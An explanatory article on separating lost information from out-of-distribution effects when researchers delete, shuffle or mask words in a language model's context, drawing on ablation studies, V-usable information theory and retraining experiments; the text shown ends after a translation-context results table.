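# Separating lost information from out-of-distribution effects when a language model's context is altered

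## Why a drop in accuracy has two possible causes

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To find out which of those earlier words a model uses, researchers delete, shuffle or replace some of them and measure how much worse the predictions become. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because it has two possible causes. The change may have removed information the model needed. It may also have made the text unlike the model's training data, which can make predictions worse even when the text still contains all the information the model needs. Many claims about how language models use text depend on which of the two happened.

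### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model's context is the text it receives before it predicts. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the context "so long and thanks for" assigns the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens correspond roughly to words. A question typed to a chatbot is also a context, and the reply is a series of predicted tokens.

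Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, usually measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm. *Learning from Context* (2026) gives an example with invented probabilities, using the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven." Suppose a model with the full context gives "oven" a probability of 20%, for a loss of −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats. With only the last four words, "put it in the", the probability falls to 5% and the loss rises to 3.00 nats. The older words therefore appear to reduce the loss by 1.39 nats.

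Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all the words in a test text. If every word had the same probabilities as "oven", the perplexity would be 5 with the full context and 20 with the short one, as if the model were choosing among 5 or 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and an extra 0.69 nats of average loss doubles it. For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers usually measure accuracy instead.

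The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable next time. The training distribution is the mix of texts in that body, including how common each kind is. Predictions can be very inaccurate on text outside that mix. Jurafsky and Martin compare simple word-counting models built from Shakespeare with others built from the *Wall Street Journal*, and find almost no overlap even in the short phrases they generate; such models are "pretty useless as predictors" of each other's texts. Modern networks tolerate far more variety, but an article without its nouns, or with its words in random order, is still out-of-distribution input for nearly all of them, meaning input of a kind that was absent or very rare in training.

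### Ways of altering a context

The common alterations all fit on the chef's sentence. Here the last four words stay as they were, and only the older ones change.

| Alteration | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | The chef mixed the dough and put it in the |
| Truncation | put it in the |
| Deleting function words | chef mixed dough put it in the |
| Deleting content words | The the and put it in the |
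| Shuffling | The dough and chef the mixed put it in the |
| Masking | The ____ mixed the ____ and put it in the |
| Replacement | The clerk mixed the paint and put it in the |

Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs; function words are the rest, such as articles and prepositions. The blanks in the masked version stand for a placeholder symbol.

Each alteration removes information and also makes the text odd, in proportions that vary. Shuffling keeps every word but destroys the grammar. Replacement can leave good English, but it adds misleading evidence, since mentions of clerks and paint make ovens seem less likely. *Learning from Context* warns that even truncation results can reflect the abrupt boundary and the model's handling of word positions, as well as the missing words.

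### The study that set the pattern

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that much later work copies or disputes. The researchers tested LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a standard design before the transformer became dominant. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary in a fixed-size list of numbers. The researchers used the Penn Treebank, which has 0.9 million training tokens of *Wall Street Journal* news, and WikiText-2, which has 2.1 million from Wikipedia. On unaltered held-out text, the models reached perplexities of 59 and 67 respectively. The researchers trained the models only on clean text and made all the alterations at test time, which is the evaluation-only design.

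"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" first truncated the context given to an LSTM language model. Once the model had the most recent 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank, or 250 on WikiText-2, restoring all the older text improved perplexity by only about 1%. This is the source of the often repeated claim that an LSTM uses 200 tokens of context. That figure is an average over very different words. To predict a determiner such as "the", the model relied on roughly the last 10 tokens, while infrequent words needed more than 200. Changing the size of the network changed its overall perplexity but not this pattern.

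Word order mattered over much shorter distances. Working with 300 tokens of context, the researchers shuffled or reversed a 20-token window and moved it further and further back. The damage was large within the most recent 20 tokens, about one sentence, and negligible beyond them. They also scrambled everything older than a given point, which stopped affecting the loss once that point was 50 tokens away. A model that ignored distant text would give the same result, so as a control they replaced the distant words with a random passage from the training set, and the loss rose. Past 50 tokens, then, the model still used which words appeared but not their order, and it did so until the 150 or 250 tokens at which truncation became harmless. The researchers concluded that the model keeps only a rough sense of topic from far away.

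Deleting words by type gave similar results. When the deletions began 5 tokens before the target, removing all the content words raised perplexity on the Penn Treebank by about 65%, while removing the same number of tokens at random raised it by 17%. Removing the function words raised perplexity by about 15%, no more than a random deletion of the same size. Beyond 20 tokens from the target, only the content words had much influence.

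Khandelwal and colleagues knew that their models had not been trained on altered text. They wanted to learn how an ordinarily trained LSTM uses its context, and training on shuffled text would have produced a different model. They wrote that "the mismatch in training and test is a necessary part of experiment design", and that the measured losses are upper bounds, likely to be lower for a model trained to handle the alterations. Some of their findings are therefore much more certain than others. If scrambling the words beyond 50 tokens does no harm to a model that was never trained on scrambled text, then the model gained nothing from their order. The 15% figure for nearby function words is harder to interpret. The researchers attributed it to the role of these words in keeping the text grammatical, which could mean that the grammar provided useful information or that unfamiliar, ungrammatical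 text disrupted the model's predictions.

Two other results in the same paper suggest that the second effect was not small. In the first, some target words had already appeared within the previous 50 tokens, where the model could copy them. Deleting those earlier appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%, while replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%, and the researchers remarked that the replacements seemed to confuse the model. The comparison is not clean, because a wrong word can be misleading as well as unexpected. In the second, an LSTM that Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio had trained in 2017 to work with only 13 tokens of context had a perplexity about 8% higher than with unlimited context. Cutting the 2018 models' context to 13 tokens at test time raised their perplexity by 25%. Khandelwal and colleagues attributed the gap to the difference in training, which would mean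 that unfamiliarity caused roughly two thirds of the 25% increase. The models differed in other ways too, so the fraction is only suggestive.

The 2018 distances no longer describe current language models, but at first they seemed to hold for transformers, which can access any earlier token directly. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that scrambling the first 256 of 512 tokens had minimal effect on predictions more than 50 tokens later. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues altered up to 6,000 distant tokens in the input of a model that accepts about 8,000. Overall perplexity barely changed, although predictions of rare words got worse. They used published models because training their own would have taken immense computing resources, a common reason for choosing the evaluation-only design.

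Later models benefit from word order at longer distances. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared intact with scrambled contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that word order still helped at distances approaching 1,000 tokens, the limit of the measurements. The benefit per token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, with no cutoff at 50 tokens or anywhere else. A version closer to the 2018 test scrambled one distant band of text and left nearer text intact. In that version, the effect shrank faster but stayed positive. Context windows have meanwhile grown much larger, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one of a million tokens.

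The design is less dated than the numbers. Barenholtz also did not retrain the models, so the measured benefit of word order includes any harm caused by scrambled prose being unfamiliar to them. As a control, Barenholtz ran the same procedure on random sequences of tokens, and the effect almost disappeared. But shuffling a random sequence does not make it more unfamiliar, so the control does not address this problem.

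### The objection

O'Connor and Andreas (2021) point out in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* that a model might be unable to use distant context and still do worse when the structure of that context changes at test time. Researchers using the evaluation-only design would then wrongly conclude that the model uses distant context. To avoid this problem, O'Connor and Andreas trained models on altered text.

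Two invented cases show how the same rise in loss can have either cause. In the first, the context is "Anna lent Ben ten pounds last week, so the money is owed to", and the model gives "Anna" a probability of 80%. When the opening clause is shuffled into "week Ben pounds lent last Anna ten", that probability drops to 40%, and "Ben" gets about the same. The loss has risen by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The shuffled clause no longer determines who lent to whom, and training on shuffled sentences would not recover that information.

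In the chef example, "oven" has a probability of 20% when the older words are in order and 10% when they are scrambled, so the loss again rises by 0.69 nats. But "chef", "mixed" and "dough" are all still there, and a reader who knew the words had been scrambled would predict "oven" as confidently as before. Suppose the model, too, had used only the presence of those words. Then it does worse because jumbled text in its training data was mostly followed by more jumbled text, so it moves some probability towards junk. Training on shuffled text should correct this and bring the probability of "oven" back towards 20%.

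The rise in loss that would remain after such training is the lost information. The additional rise in a model without that training is the out-of-distribution effect. Most real alterations presumably cause some of each, and a single test of a model trained on clean text gives only their sum. The same problem affects larger and newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) notes that raw accuracy on damaged input mixes lost information with a drift towards a single answer.

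Confusing the two causes leads people to misidentify what a model relies on. When a model's answer changes after a paragraph is deleted from a document, the cause may be the gap left by the deletion rather than the loss of the paragraph's information. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that the answer relied on the paragraph, and a test of whether the model used the right evidence would pass or fail it for no good reason.

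Shortening a prompt saves money because providers charge by the token (Anthropic asks $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1), but it raises the same question. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that gets most of its savings by deleting very common words such as "the" and "of", because it treats each as carrying little information. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that most models keep their performance across four tasks when the least important 20% of a prompt is removed. Deeper cuts reduce accuracy more. *Telegraph English* (2026) rewrites prompts in a terse symbolic notation at about half their length. With these prompts, GPT-4.1 lost 0.9 percentage points on questions about headline facts, while on questions about fine details GPT-4o lost 3.1 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost 9.5.

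The right response to the 9.5-point drop depends on its cause. If the notation omits details that the model needs, the user has to restore words and pay for longer prompts. If the details are all present but the notation is unfamiliar to the model, the user can keep the short prompts and train the model on the notation. GPT-4o still answered 96.5% of the detailed questions from the shortened text, so most of the answers must have survived the rewriting. But unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because a small model may be unable to extract some details from such dense notation even after extensive training, and those details are effectively lost to that model.

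## Theory: usable information and the two parts of a drop

A detail that is still in the text but that a model cannot use counts as lost only under a measure of information that depends on the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, and O'Connor and Andreas based their experiments on it. A researcher can use it to divide a drop into lost information and the effect of unfamiliar input, although the second figure can also include something else.

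### Information a model can use

The standard measure comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. Suppose a reader has to assign probabilities to the next word, Y, without any context. The lowest average loss any reader could reach is the entropy of Y. If the reader can see the context, X, the lowest possible loss is usually smaller, and the difference is the mutual information between X and Y. Shannon's definition puts no limit on the reader's computing power.

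O'Connor and Andreas illustrate the problem with a context that gives the hash of a user's password and ends "The user's password is". A hash is a string computed from the password by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Few passwords produce any given hash, so a reader who could try them all would be almost certain of what comes next. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely passwords and only one matches. The hash then provides ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats, of Shannon information about the password. A language model cannot search through a trillion passwords before its next prediction, so the hash does not reduce its loss.

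Xu and colleagues therefore start by choosing a class of predictors, V. For language models, V might contain every model that a given network design can become, one for each setting of its internal numbers. Three definitions follow:

- Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach without the context.
- Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach with the context.
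- Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X) is the predictive V-information, or usable information, that the context provides about the next word.

In the password example, Iᵥ is about zero when V is a class of language models, so deleting the hash removes 27.6 nats of Shannon information but almost no usable information. If V contains every possible function, Iᵥ equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only certain linear predictors, Iᵥ equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y. The amount of usable information therefore depends on both the text and the class of models.

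Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. V must contain, for every prediction that one of its models can make, a model that makes the same prediction regardless of the context. Neural networks usually satisfy this condition, because setting some of their weights to zero removes the effect of an input. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, because when a context doesn't improve predictions, V still contains a model that does equally well without it.

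The guarantee applies only to averages. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also define a value for each example, which can be negative. They trained BERT to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. For "Wash you!", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, the value was −4.6 bits. This means the model given the sentence assigned the correct label a probability about 25 times lower than a model given no input did.

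### The share that an alteration removes

O'Connor and Andreas wanted to know how much of the benefit of older text survives an alteration. In their setting the most recent words stay intact and only the older ones change. They define the ablated information as

ablated information = [Iᵥ(full context) − Iᵥ(altered context)] / [Iᵥ(full context) − Iᵥ(recent words only)]

where each Iᵥ is usable information about the next word, and the altered context includes the intact recent words. The denominator is the usable information that the older text adds to the recent words. The numerator is the part of it that disappears when the researcher alters the older text. A result of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing usable, and a result of 1 means that it did as much damage as removing the older text altogether.

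Every Iᵥ in the formula is Hᵥ(Y) minus a loss, so Hᵥ(Y) cancels out and three losses remain:

ablated information = (retrained loss − full-context loss) / (short-context loss − full-context loss)

The retrained loss comes from a model trained and tested on altered text, the full-context loss from one trained and tested on clean text, and the short-context loss from one trained and tested on only the recent words. This design ensures that no model is tested on an unfamiliar kind of input.

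A small denominator makes the ratio unreliable. If the older text improves the loss by only 0.04 nats, an error of 0.01 nats in the retrained loss changes the ablated information by 25 percentage points. The percentages are therefore best read alongside the losses used to compute them.

### Splitting the drop

The evaluation-only design supplies a fourth loss, which the formula does not use: the loss of the clean-trained model on altered text. The drop in an evaluation-only experiment is

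total drop = evaluation-only loss − full-context loss

Subtracting the retrained loss and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but divides it into two parts:

total drop = (retrained loss − full-context loss) + (evaluation-only loss − retrained loss)

The first bracket is the lost information, which is also the numerator of the ablated information. The second bracket is the out-of-distribution effect, or shift cost. Both models in the second bracket receive the same altered text, so they have the same information available, but only one of them was trained on text of that kind.

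Suppose a researcher shuffles the older part of a context and gets these invented results:

| Training text | Test text | Average loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Full context | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| Altered context | Altered context | 3.02 | 20.5 |
| Full context | Altered context | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| Recent words only | Recent words only | 3.10 | 22.2 |

The total drop is 0.12 nats, of which 0.02 is lost information and 0.10 comes from the distribution shift. Before shuffling, the older text provided 3.10 − 3.00 = 0.10 nats of usable information, so shuffling removed 20% of it.

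Without the retrained model, the researcher might count the whole drop of 0.12 nats as lost information and get 120%, which would mean the alteration removed more information than the older text contained. That is impossible, because a model trained on the altered text could ignore the older part and do as well as the short-context model. The lost information is therefore at most 0.10 nats, and at least 0.02 nats of the drop must come from the distribution shift.

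This gives evaluation-only studies a check that takes little compute. The shift cost is at least the evaluation-only loss minus the short-context loss, and one short-context model works for every alteration of the same stretch of text. However, the check misses a lot. In the example, it detects only 0.02 of the 0.10 nats of shift cost, and it would have detected none if the evaluation-only loss had been 3.09.

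### When the shift cost comes out negative

In theory, the shift cost cannot be negative. By definition, the altered-trained model has the lowest loss on altered text of any model in V. The clean-trained model is also in V, so its loss on the same text cannot be lower.

In practice, nobody knows that a trained model is the best in its class. Training lowers the loss on a finite sample of text, and the resulting model may do worse on new text. Researchers therefore estimate each loss on held-out text. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of such estimates. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimated usable information differs from the true value by no more than

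4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where N is the number of examples, B is the largest size that any log-probability can have, and R measures how flexible the class of models is. Take a million examples, B = 10 and δ = 0.05. Even without R, which can be large for neural networks, the limit is 0.049 nats, more than twice the lost information in the invented example. This is a worst-case figure for independent examples, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, the mathematics alone does not justify trust in a difference of 0.02 nats, so researchers need to repeat the training and see how much the results vary.

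Unequal training is a more practical problem. Suppose the altered-trained model stops learning too early and reaches a loss of 3.06 instead of 3.02. The lost information then appears to be 0.06 nats instead of 0.02, and the out-of-distribution effect 0.06 instead of 0.10. Both pairs add up to 0.12, so you can't detect the mistake from the total. If the clean-trained model has had far more training, it may do better on altered text than the model trained for it, which would make the measured out-of-distribution effect negative.

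Measuring by accuracy can also reverse the sign of the shift cost, because training minimises loss and the model with the lowest loss is not always the most accurate. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about an altered text. The clean-trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on seven questions and 1% on the other three. Its accuracy is 70%, but its three confident mistakes raise its average loss to 1.74 nats. The altered-trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on six questions and 45% on the other four. Its accuracy is 60% and its average loss is 0.63 nats. The shift cost is therefore 1.11 nats when measured by loss and minus 10 percentage points when measured by accuracy.

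Loss and accuracy also diverge in real training. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the training data, the estimated usable information was at its lowest for all four, while accuracy on new examples had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun to assign lower probability to correct answers long before they began to choose wrong ones. This change would look large in a split based on loss and very small in one based on accuracy.

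### Whether deleting words can add information

Deleting words cannot tell a reader anything new, so it seems that lost information could never be negative. For Shannon information, this follows from the data processing inequality: no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) extends the result to any loss with a finite set of possible answers, including the error rate on a multiple-choice test. The proof allows every possible decision rule, so a reader of the original text can always process it first and then do whatever a reader of the processed text would do.

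Usable information does not follow this rule, because the models in V may be unable to do the processing themselves. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Decrypting them adds no Shannon information but turns text that a language model cannot use into text that it can. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, such a transformation can "only make existing information more usable". For the same reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against treating the usable information in the original text as an upper limit.

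Deletion can have the same effect. Let V contain only models that see the last seven words. Such a model sees "the dough and put it in the" when the context is "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the". If the researcher deletes the function words from the older part, the model sees "chef mixed dough put it in the", which now includes "chef" and "mixed". If the best model's probability for "oven" rises from 15% to 20%, its loss falls by 0.29 nats, and the lost information for this sentence is −0.29, which more training data would not change.

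O'Connor and Andreas faced this question when their models predicted better from distant text reduced to its content words than from the full text. They noted that V-information is non-negative by definition and attributed the gain to their finite data. But the definition only guarantees that each context's V-information is non-negative when compared with no context. The lost information is the difference between two such amounts, so it can be negative.

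A stronger condition on V would rule out a real gain from deletion. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proves that giving a model an additional input cannot reduce usable information, as long as the model class can ignore that input and a constant replaces it when it is missing. A model that receives content words and function words as separate inputs therefore has at least as much usable information as one that receives the content words and a constant. But ordinary text mixes the two kinds of word, and deletion also changes the positions of the words that remain. The guarantee applies to ordinary text only if V contains a model that reads the full text and makes the same predictions as the best content-word model.

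A large transformer may come close to this, since it can learn to give function words little weight. Learning to do so may take up capacity that a smaller model could otherwise use for prediction. Overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text, is also a plausible explanation of the result, but the theory can explain it without overfitting. Training on much more text would help distinguish these explanations, because a gain caused by overfitting should shrink as the data grow, while a gain from more usable text could persist.

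### Two cues for the same word

The split also has a limitation that perfect training would not remove. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a single trained model's prediction changes, the cause is unambiguously the change to its input. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. The altered-trained model may therefore use the text differently from the clean-trained one, and the shift cost would include that difference.

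In "The actress, Mrs Novak, said that she", both "actress" and "Mrs" indicate the pronoun. If the two cues always occur together in the training text, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by learning either one alone. The title model is a clean-trained model that uses only "Mrs". It gives "she" a probability of 90% when "Mrs" is present and 45% when it is not. The blanks themselves do not affect its predictions. The invented losses below show what happens when a researcher masks one cue or both, each time training a new model on text with the same masking.

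| Masked words | Title model's loss | Retrained model's loss | Lost information | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| "Mrs" | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "actress" | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |

When "Mrs" is missing, the retrained model learns to use "actress" instead, so no usable information is lost. The whole drop therefore counts as shift cost, even though the title model's performance fell because it lost the only cue it used, not because the strange input disrupted it. A researcher who dismissed the shift cost as an artefact would wrongly conclude that the title model did not rely on "Mrs".

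An occupation model would use only "actress", but it might also react badly to blanks. Masking "Mrs" would leave its cue in place, but the blank could still lower its probability for "she" from 90% to 45%. Its lost information would again be 0 and its shift cost 0.69. We therefore can't use the four losses to tell whether a model relied on the missing word or was disrupted by the blank. Masking a word with no bearing on the pronoun would help separate the two cases, because it would harm only the occupation model's predictions.

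Which of these models a researcher gets may depend on chance. Hase and colleagues argue that a model's predictions on inputs absent from its training data depend partly on its random initial weights. Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing any word with a mask symbol produces the same input, about which the classifier has learned nothing from the data. Two models that perform equally well on clean text can therefore differ in the part of the drop caused by distribution shift, even though the lost information would be the same for both.

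Statisticians have studied the same problem in tables of data. The usual test of a column's importance shuffles its values and measures how much worse a trained model predicts. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that when columns are related, shuffling creates cases that the model has never seen, such as pregnant men. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten columns with known weights, and gave two of the columns a correlation of 0.9. For random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, the shuffling test ranked these two above three other columns with the same weight. Training new models after the shuffling instead lowered the importance of the correlated columns, because each could partly replace the other. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect.

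Such gaps are hard to interpret in real data. Hooker and Mentch also used random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature seemed important in the shuffling test but quite unimportant after retraining. The original forest may have relied on temperature while the retrained one used related columns, such as the month. The original forest may also have predicted poorly when shuffling created impossible combinations, such as freezing days in July. Either explanation fits the two rankings.

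*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of reliance. Model reliance is how much one trained model depends on a variable. Algorithm reliance compares models trained with and without the variable. Model class reliance is the range of dependence among all models that predict about equally well. For "Mrs", algorithm reliance is zero, but model class reliance ranges from no dependence, in a model that uses only "actress", to complete dependence, in the title model. Lost information corresponds to algorithm reliance, so it cannot show what a particular model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) similarly treats accuracy after retraining as a proxy for the mutual information between the altered input and the correct label, a quantity that does not involve the original model.

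Removing related cues together solves part of the problem. In the example, masking both "Mrs" and "actress" reveals the 0.69 nats that masking either word alone does not. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of columns and retraining, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the remove-and-retrain method, notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. But the researcher has to know which cues belong together, and searching for them takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary of only 100 words contains 4,950 pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues considered even one retraining per word impractical and tested single words on a fixed model instead.

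## Language models trained with, without and on altered context

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new language model for each alteration they studied. Some drastic alterations removed little of the usable information, but others removed most of it. The paper's abstract omits this second result.

### The experiment

O'Connor and Andreas used the architecture of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, but trained their models from random weights instead of starting with OpenAI's trained ones. They used WikiText-103, about 100 million words of English Wikipedia. This dataset is tiny by current standards, which reduced the compute needed for repeated training. They trained each kind of model twice, from different random weights, to see how much the results depended on chance.

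Each training example consisted of 512 tokens of older text followed by clean text. The researchers altered only the older text and measured the loss only on the clean text, so every model had to predict the same ordinary prose and could learn grammar from it. The other two losses in the formula for ablated information came from two reference models: a full-information model trained with the older text intact, and a no-information model trained without it.

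The researchers measured ablated information at two distances. In the mid-range condition, the model predicted the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and in the long-range condition, the next 256. At least 256 unaltered tokens separated every long-range target from the altered text. Older text generally helps less at that distance, so the same increase in loss is a larger percentage of its benefit. Figures of 41% for mid-range and 84% for long-range may therefore reflect similar increases in loss, measured in nats.

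### Word order

| Change to the older 512 tokens | Ablated information, mid-range | Ablated information, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffling the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffling the sentences but leaving each one intact | 17% | 14% |
| Substituting earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling the words within each group of three consecutive words can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog", yet it removed only 14% of the usable information at mid-range. Reordering whole sentences also did little harm at either distance. The models seem to have gained little from following an argument or a story from one sentence to the next.

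O'Connor and Andreas tested the common idea that distant text mainly tells a model the topic and style of a document by replacing the older 512 tokens with the 512 tokens that came before them in the same article. The topic usually stayed the same, but more than half the benefit disappeared. So the models were using something more specific than the topic, such as which people and places the article had just mentioned.

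Shuffling all the words removed 84% of the long-range benefit, which seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that word order beyond 50 tokens made no difference to LSTMs. Even shuffling within groups of three removed 41%. Names may be part of the reason. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, contexts of every length up to 1,023 tokens. The loss on most kinds of word levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens, but the loss on proper nouns kept falling well past 162. If much of the long-range benefit comes from repeating names, separating a first name from its surname would do a lot of harm. O'Connor and Andreas did not test this, and their long-range percentages are also less certain than their shorter-range ones because the total long-range benefit was so small.

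### Which words matter

The researchers also deleted words by type. The mid-range models lost 20% of the usable information with only nouns left, and 13% with nouns and verbs. They lost considerably more with only function words. At long range, models given only the content words predicted slightly better than the full-information model.

The abstract of O'Connor and Andreas's paper overstates these results. It lists shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything but nouns among several changes that "remove less than 15% of the usable information" at both mid and long range. But the body of the paper gives 20% for keeping only nouns at mid-range and 55% for shuffling within sentences at long range. The claim holds for some other changes, such as keeping nouns and verbs at mid-range (13%) or reordering sentences at long range (14%). People who cite the 15% figure as evidence that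 distant word order hardly matters are relying on a number that the experiment contradicts.

Function words can still be useful to a language model, despite these results. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text without any function words. They then tested whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, with the pairs altered in the same way as the training text. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 72.7% for models trained and tested on normal English and 50% for guessing. Models trained on text with randomly chosen function words in the usual places reached 67.0%.

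The two experiments measure different things. O'Connor and Andreas removed function words only from distant text and left the current sentence intact. Yang and colleagues removed them everywhere, including from the training sentences. Their 12-point drop therefore includes the effects of grammar the models never learned as well as clues missing from the test sentences. Retraining removes the out-of-distribution effect, but altering all of the training text can also make the language harder to learn. O'Connor and Andreas avoided most of this problem because they left half of each example unaltered.

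### The same alterations without retraining

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated many of the alterations in the evaluation-only design of Khandelwal and colleagues, which needed one more model. They filled the gaps left by deleted words with padding, a special token that carries no meaning, and for the no-information test they replaced all 512 older tokens with padding. A model trained without padding might have predicted poorly because of the padding itself, which would have spoiled both kinds of test. So the researchers trained the extra model on clean text but cut off a random amount of the older context and put padding in its place. This prepared the model for missing context, but its training data included no shuffled sentences or lists of bare nouns.

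At mid-range, shuffling within groups of three was among the least harmful alterations whether or not the model had trained on it. This suggests that a clean-trained model can tolerate some local disorder, and that testing such a model without retraining it is not badly misleading for this alteration.

Deleting words, by contrast, did little harm to models trained on the shortened text but a lot of harm to the clean-trained model. Since that model had seen padding in training, the remaining text probably caused the harm. Hardly anything in Wikipedia reads like several hundred nouns in a row, and a model given such a list may well predict another noun. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, found that after one unexpected word, a model's predictions are roughly a blend of what usually follows that word and what the rest of the sentence suggests, so a context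 full of unusual word sequences can make predictions much less accurate.

If the researchers had only tested the clean-trained model on altered context, they could have concluded that transformers depend heavily on the function words in distant text. Much of that apparent dependence arose because the altered text was unlike the model's training data. Some of it may still have been real, as in the example of "Mrs" and "actress", if the clean-trained model did use those words and the retrained models learned to predict text without them. The split between lost information and out-of-distribution effects is also approximate, because the padded model and the full-information model were trained slightly differently.

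### Better predictions from fewer words

The long-range gain from deleting function words appeared in repeated training runs, so an unlucky random start doesn't explain it. O'Connor and Andreas suspected overfitting. Their model's perplexity was about 11% worse on held-out text than on its training text, which shows that it had partly memorised the latter. Deleting the function words left fewer accidental details to memorise but kept most of the meaning.

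In a follow-up test of the models that read only nouns and verbs, the researchers replaced the padding that deletion had left in the older stretch with nouns and verbs from even further back in the article. If the models had simply gained from a compact kind of text, more of it should have helped. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range. The researchers considered this consistent with overfitting, since putting information back gives a model more to memorise.

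This is weak support, because both changes are very small and the same result would follow if nouns and verbs from more than 512 tokens back added no new information. Training on much more text would be a stronger test of whether overfitting caused the original gain.

The answer also affects the other percentages, because a poorly trained full-information model makes every alteration look less destructive than it is. Suppose the full-information model's loss is 0.05 nats below the no-information model's, and an altered-trained model's loss is 0.01 nats above the full-information model's. The ablated information is then 0.01/0.05, or 20%. But if overfitting has raised the full-information loss by 0.01 nats and left the other two losses unchanged, the correct figure is 0.02/0.06, or 33%.

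### Random sentences as context

Translation researchers met a similar problem when they added context to their models. Most translation systems used to work on one sentence at a time, while document-level systems also receive the neighbouring sentences. Some translations depend on that context, as in "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." In German, "it" has to be "sie" because "Kirche" is feminine, but the second sentence alone doesn't show what "it" refers to. Many papers reported that models trained with context translated better than models trained without it, and took the difference as the value of the context.

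Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, checked this by training translation models on useless context. Each model had two encoders, which are networks that turn text into numbers for the rest of the model to use. One encoder processed the sentence to be translated and the other processed the context. The context was either the real previous sentence, a string of words drawn at random from the vocabulary, or the same fixed sentence every time. Each model got the same kind of context in training and in testing, so models tested on random strings were already used to them.

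The table gives some of their scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, switches off random parts of a network during training, here at a rate of 10% or 30%.

| Context | Chinese to English, 10% dropout | Chinese to English, 30% dropout | English to German, 10% dropout | English to German, 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
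| None | 18.0 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Previous sentence | 19.4 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Random words | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| One fixed sentence | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 30.8 |

In Chinese-to-English translation with 10% dropout, the model given real context scored 1.4 BLEU points higher than the model without context, and the model given random words scored 1.5 points higher, although random words contain no information about the translation. Raising the dropout rate improved the model without context by 1.7 points and removed most of the advantage of context.

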